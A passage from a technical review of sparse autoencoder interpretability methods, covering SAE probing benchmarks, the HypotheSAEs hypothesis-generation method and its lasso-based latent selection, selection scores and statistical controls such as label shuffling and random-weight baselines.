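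SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. The best latent for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences but 0.64 on French ones, and it was not active on the French translation. It detected the English words rather than the concept of a living room, and labeled English examples could not have shown the difference.

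An earlier comparison by researchers at Anthropic slightly favoured SAEs. They took each latent's maximum over all tokens in a prompt, so their probes could use information from before the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes beat the ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But the figure fell to 8.7% after they gave the ordinary probes a learned way of combining tokens, so much of the apparent advantage came from using more tokens.

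SAE latents helped reveal flaws in the data. On a task to distinguish human-written from AI-written text, one latent reached an AUC of 0.82 although it responded mostly to full stops. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The ordinary probe was also most active on punctuation, so it could have revealed the flaw without an SAE.

A latent showed its clearest advantage on CoLA, a standard grammar data set. The majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 CoLA sentences. On these disputed sentences, a probe using a single latent for ungrammatical text matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. The two matched it about equally often over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones. Using only one feature limits how well a probe can learn the labellers' mistakes, but also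 how much else it can learn about grammar.

Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that SAE probes offered no consistent advantage, and they got the same result when they repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. They don't judge SAEs in general by this result. Even a perfect dictionary might help only slightly when an ordinary probe can already find the concept's direction from labels.

### When the concept is unknown

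Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these results test SAEs on the wrong task. In probing, the researcher specifies a concept and tests whether a text contains it. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so it is unsurprising that direct methods do better. They cite another evaluation, on 500 concepts, in which logistic regression and asking a language model both beat SAEs. They argue that the case for SAEs is stronger when the researcher is looking for an unknown concept, such as which properties of a headline attract clicks.

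An unknown concept here is one that the researcher could not have specified in advance as the answer. The concept itself can be familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks. An ordinary probe can predict clicks, but it combines everything relevant into one direction, which someone still has to interpret. A dictionary of learned features gives the researcher separate candidate concepts instead.

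Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned this into a method called HypotheSAEs. It trains an SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text, and then uses the lasso to select latents that predict an outcome y. For a numerical outcome, the lasso minimises

(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ (|β₁| + … + |βₘ|),

where Z has one row for each of N texts and one column per latent, and β contains the coefficients. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the method adjusts λ until the desired number remains. A language model then reads texts on which each selected latent is strongly or weakly active and proposes a description, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

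The description may predict the outcome less well than the latent did. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the absolute difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property. Then S for the description differs from S for the latent by at most

(1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(P(description absent), P(latent inactive)),

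where precision is how often the latent is active when the description applies, and recall is how often the description applies when the latent is active. Suppose a latent separates click rates by 0.15 and both properties are absent from 95% of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.95, the description must separate the rates by at least 0.097. If they are 0.8, the formula guarantees nothing. In their results for headlines, most significant descriptions had separations of 0.09 to 0.16, so the guarantee is useful only for very accurate descriptions.

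The HypotheSAEs paper therefore tested the descriptions directly on held-out texts. A language model marked which texts fit each description, and a regression tested whether the marks predicted the outcome. The outcomes were click rates for headlines, ratings for restaurant reviews, and the speaker's party for speeches in the US Congress. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per data set, so the Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 45 were significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the three competing methods.

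If none of the 60 had a real relationship to the outcome, we would expect 0.15 significant results, so chance can't explain 45. But the search was much easier than choosing among 65,536 latents with ten labels, because the SAEs had only about 1,000 latents and the training sets ranged from 8,800 pairs of headlines to 200,000 reviews.

Held-out data makes the threshold less strict, but a large search still requires extra labels. In the example with random halves, ten labels would leave about 64 chance matches and perhaps one real latent. Testing these 65 candidates on new texts requires a P-value below 0.05/65, so a latent must match eleven new labels without error. The total is 21 labels, the same as before. Held-out data does provide a fair test of the description, which someone wrote after seeing the first set of texts.

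The new hypotheses also added to earlier research. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses about the speeches, of which 33 were significant. Adding these to a published list of phrases typical of each party raised the AUC for predicting a speaker's party from 0.61 to 0.74, and 28 remained significant after accounting for the phrases.

This is good evidence that selecting latents can find useful concepts, but the method needs an outcome with thousands of known values, so someone who has only activations cannot use it to decide which latents to examine. Some settings provide the outcome without extra labeling. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares responses from different language models, where the label is which model wrote the response. An accompanying post, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, reports that Grok 4 stated its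 assumptions more carefully than other leading models of the time. The same approach produced hypotheses about corrupted characters and the use of backticks around code, because it selects latents that distinguish the models, whether they reflect formatting or reasoning.

### Comparing texts by their latents

Clustering and nearest-neighbour search use all the latents together, but sparsity can keep thousands of irrelevant ones from hiding a concept. If two texts each have 64 active latents out of 65,536, and latents are coded as 1 when active and 0 otherwise, the squared distance between the texts is 128 minus twice the number of active latents they share. Two unrelated texts with random active latents share one only about 6% of the time, so even one in common makes a text closer than most. Doubling the width at the same L0 halves that figure to 3%, and the extra latents add no noise when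 they stay inactive.

Combining tokens can undo this advantage. If each latent is active on a random half of texts, two unrelated texts differ on about 32,768 latents, with a standard deviation of 128. A concept represented by a single latent changes this count by only one, which is much smaller than the random variation.

Wang and colleagues compared averaging across tokens before and after encoding. Their token-level SAEs encoded each token separately and averaged the results, while their chunk-level SAEs averaged a passage's activations and encoded the average with about 128 latents. The task was to find another passage from the same document when the two had few words in common. The best chunk-level SAE ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. Sparsity may not be the main reason for the difference, because the best chunk-level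 SAE was also trained to predict neighbouring passages, which rewards information about the document's subject.

Sparse codes don't solve the problem of competing concepts. Texts on the same topic may share ten latents, while texts on different topics share none. A concept that adds only one shared latent would then hardly affect which texts are neighbours, however little random noise there is.

HypotheSAEs compares latents fairly directly with clusters of the same embeddings, made by BERTopic. The lasso selected clusters that predicted the outcome, and the same language model described them. Of BERTopic's 60 hypotheses, 23 were significant, compared with 45 for latents. On headlines, BERTopic produced 1 significant hypothesis and latents produced 15. One likely reason is that BERTopic assigned each headline to one topic, whereas a headline can activate several latents, such as one for surprise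 and another for video.

Clusters did better when the groups were close to topics. Movva and colleagues created an artificial outcome from human topic labels on bills in Congress and tested how well each method recovered the topics. Latents and BERTopic had nearly equal overlap with the true topics, with F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.65. A language model rated BERTopic's descriptions closer to the true ones, at 0.88 against 0.78 for latents.

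### Which score to select by

Different selection scores can choose different latents from the same data. In the following example, half of the texts contain a concept. Mutual information measures how much knowing whether a latent is active reduces uncertainty about whether a text contains the concept. Its maximum here is 1 bit.

| Latent | Active on texts with the concept | Active on other texts | Strength when active | Difference in average strength | Mutual information |
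|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 20 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| B | 80% | 5% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.480 |
| C, active on nearly the same texts as B | 78% | 5% | 1 | 0.73 | 0.456 |
| D, active only where B is not | 5% | 0% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The difference in average strength ranks A first because A is strong when active, even though A barely distinguishes the two groups. Kantamneni and colleagues used this score for their initial selection. The score may have excluded some weak but accurate latents, though keeping 128 latents makes this less likely, and treating each latent as simply active or inactive did not significantly improve their probes.

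Mutual information ranks B and C first, but C adds almost nothing once we have B. The lasso accounts for this redundancy. If we first scale the latents to equal variance, it selects B and then D, which covers some of the texts that B misses. D could be the kind of specific latent that absorption creates, in which case a researcher would need both B and D to recover the whole concept. Without scaling, the lasso selects A first, because a strong latent needs only a small coefficient, which the lasso penalizes less.

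The choice between B and C is nearly arbitrary, and a different sample of texts could reverse it. This doesn't matter for prediction, but a researcher who reads only the selected latents shouldn't conclude that C is unrelated to the outcome. Carlson tests every latent separately partly for this reason. He points out that selecting by predictive power can remove a latent that an experiment strongly affected if that latent explains little of the overall variation. His test divides each difference by its standard error so that common latents, which vary more, don't dominate the results.

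None of these scores measures whether a difference interests the researcher. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) replaces the lasso in HypotheSAEs with models that account for known properties of the texts. In the Congress data, for example, a latent for agriculture could predict party just because one party has more rural members. Comparing speeches on the same policy area would remove that difference, but only if the researcher had thought to record the policy area.

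### Controls for claims about the model

A simple way to check the selection procedure is to shuffle the labels many times, repeating the entire search after each shuffle and recording the best score. In the example with random halves and twenty labels, the best unrelated latent would get at least 19 right in about 73% of shuffles, so a score of 19 with the real labels would be weak evidence. Like Carlson's bootstrap, shuffling preserves the correlations between latents. The researcher has to keep all the tokens from one text together when shuffling, or they will be counted as independent evidence. Even a latent that passes every statistical test can reflect something other than what the researcher thinks.

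Shuffling the labels can't detect a confound, because it breaks their link to the confound as well as to the concept. In the data on AI-written text, the latent for full stops would have passed this test easily. Only texts that have one property without the other, such as human texts that end in a full stop, could show that the latent tracks full stops rather than AI authorship.

Another control is to train an SAE on a network with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with GPT-2. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues (2025) in which such SAEs also had interpretable latents. To support a claim about what the model has learned, the trained network's latents have to predict the labels better than the random network's. HypotheSAEs doesn't need this control because its hypotheses are about headlines and speeches rather than the model.

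Showing that the model uses a concept requires changing the latent and measuring the effect on the output. Selecting latents by this effect needs no labels, but it can favour latents whose importance comes from the first principal component. A large change in almost any direction will also alter the output, so a latent's effect must be compared with a baseline. Janik and Sankaran used random directions as the baseline, measuring how much small movements along each one changed a classifier's predictions.

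In their first proposal, the candidate directions were also random, so the candidates as a group couldn't do better than the reference, and Benjamini–Hochberg should usually have accepted none. In their experiment, they instead estimated the reference from the bulk of the candidates' own scores and flagged the candidates in the tails. On a toy network with 20 hidden units, the flagged directions lined up with the boundaries between classes. They did not test SAEs, but SAE latents would suit the original comparison better than random candidates, because learned directions can differ systematically from random ones. The random directions should then cause changes of the same size as the latent does on the same inputs, so that a latent doesn't rank highly just because its activations are large.
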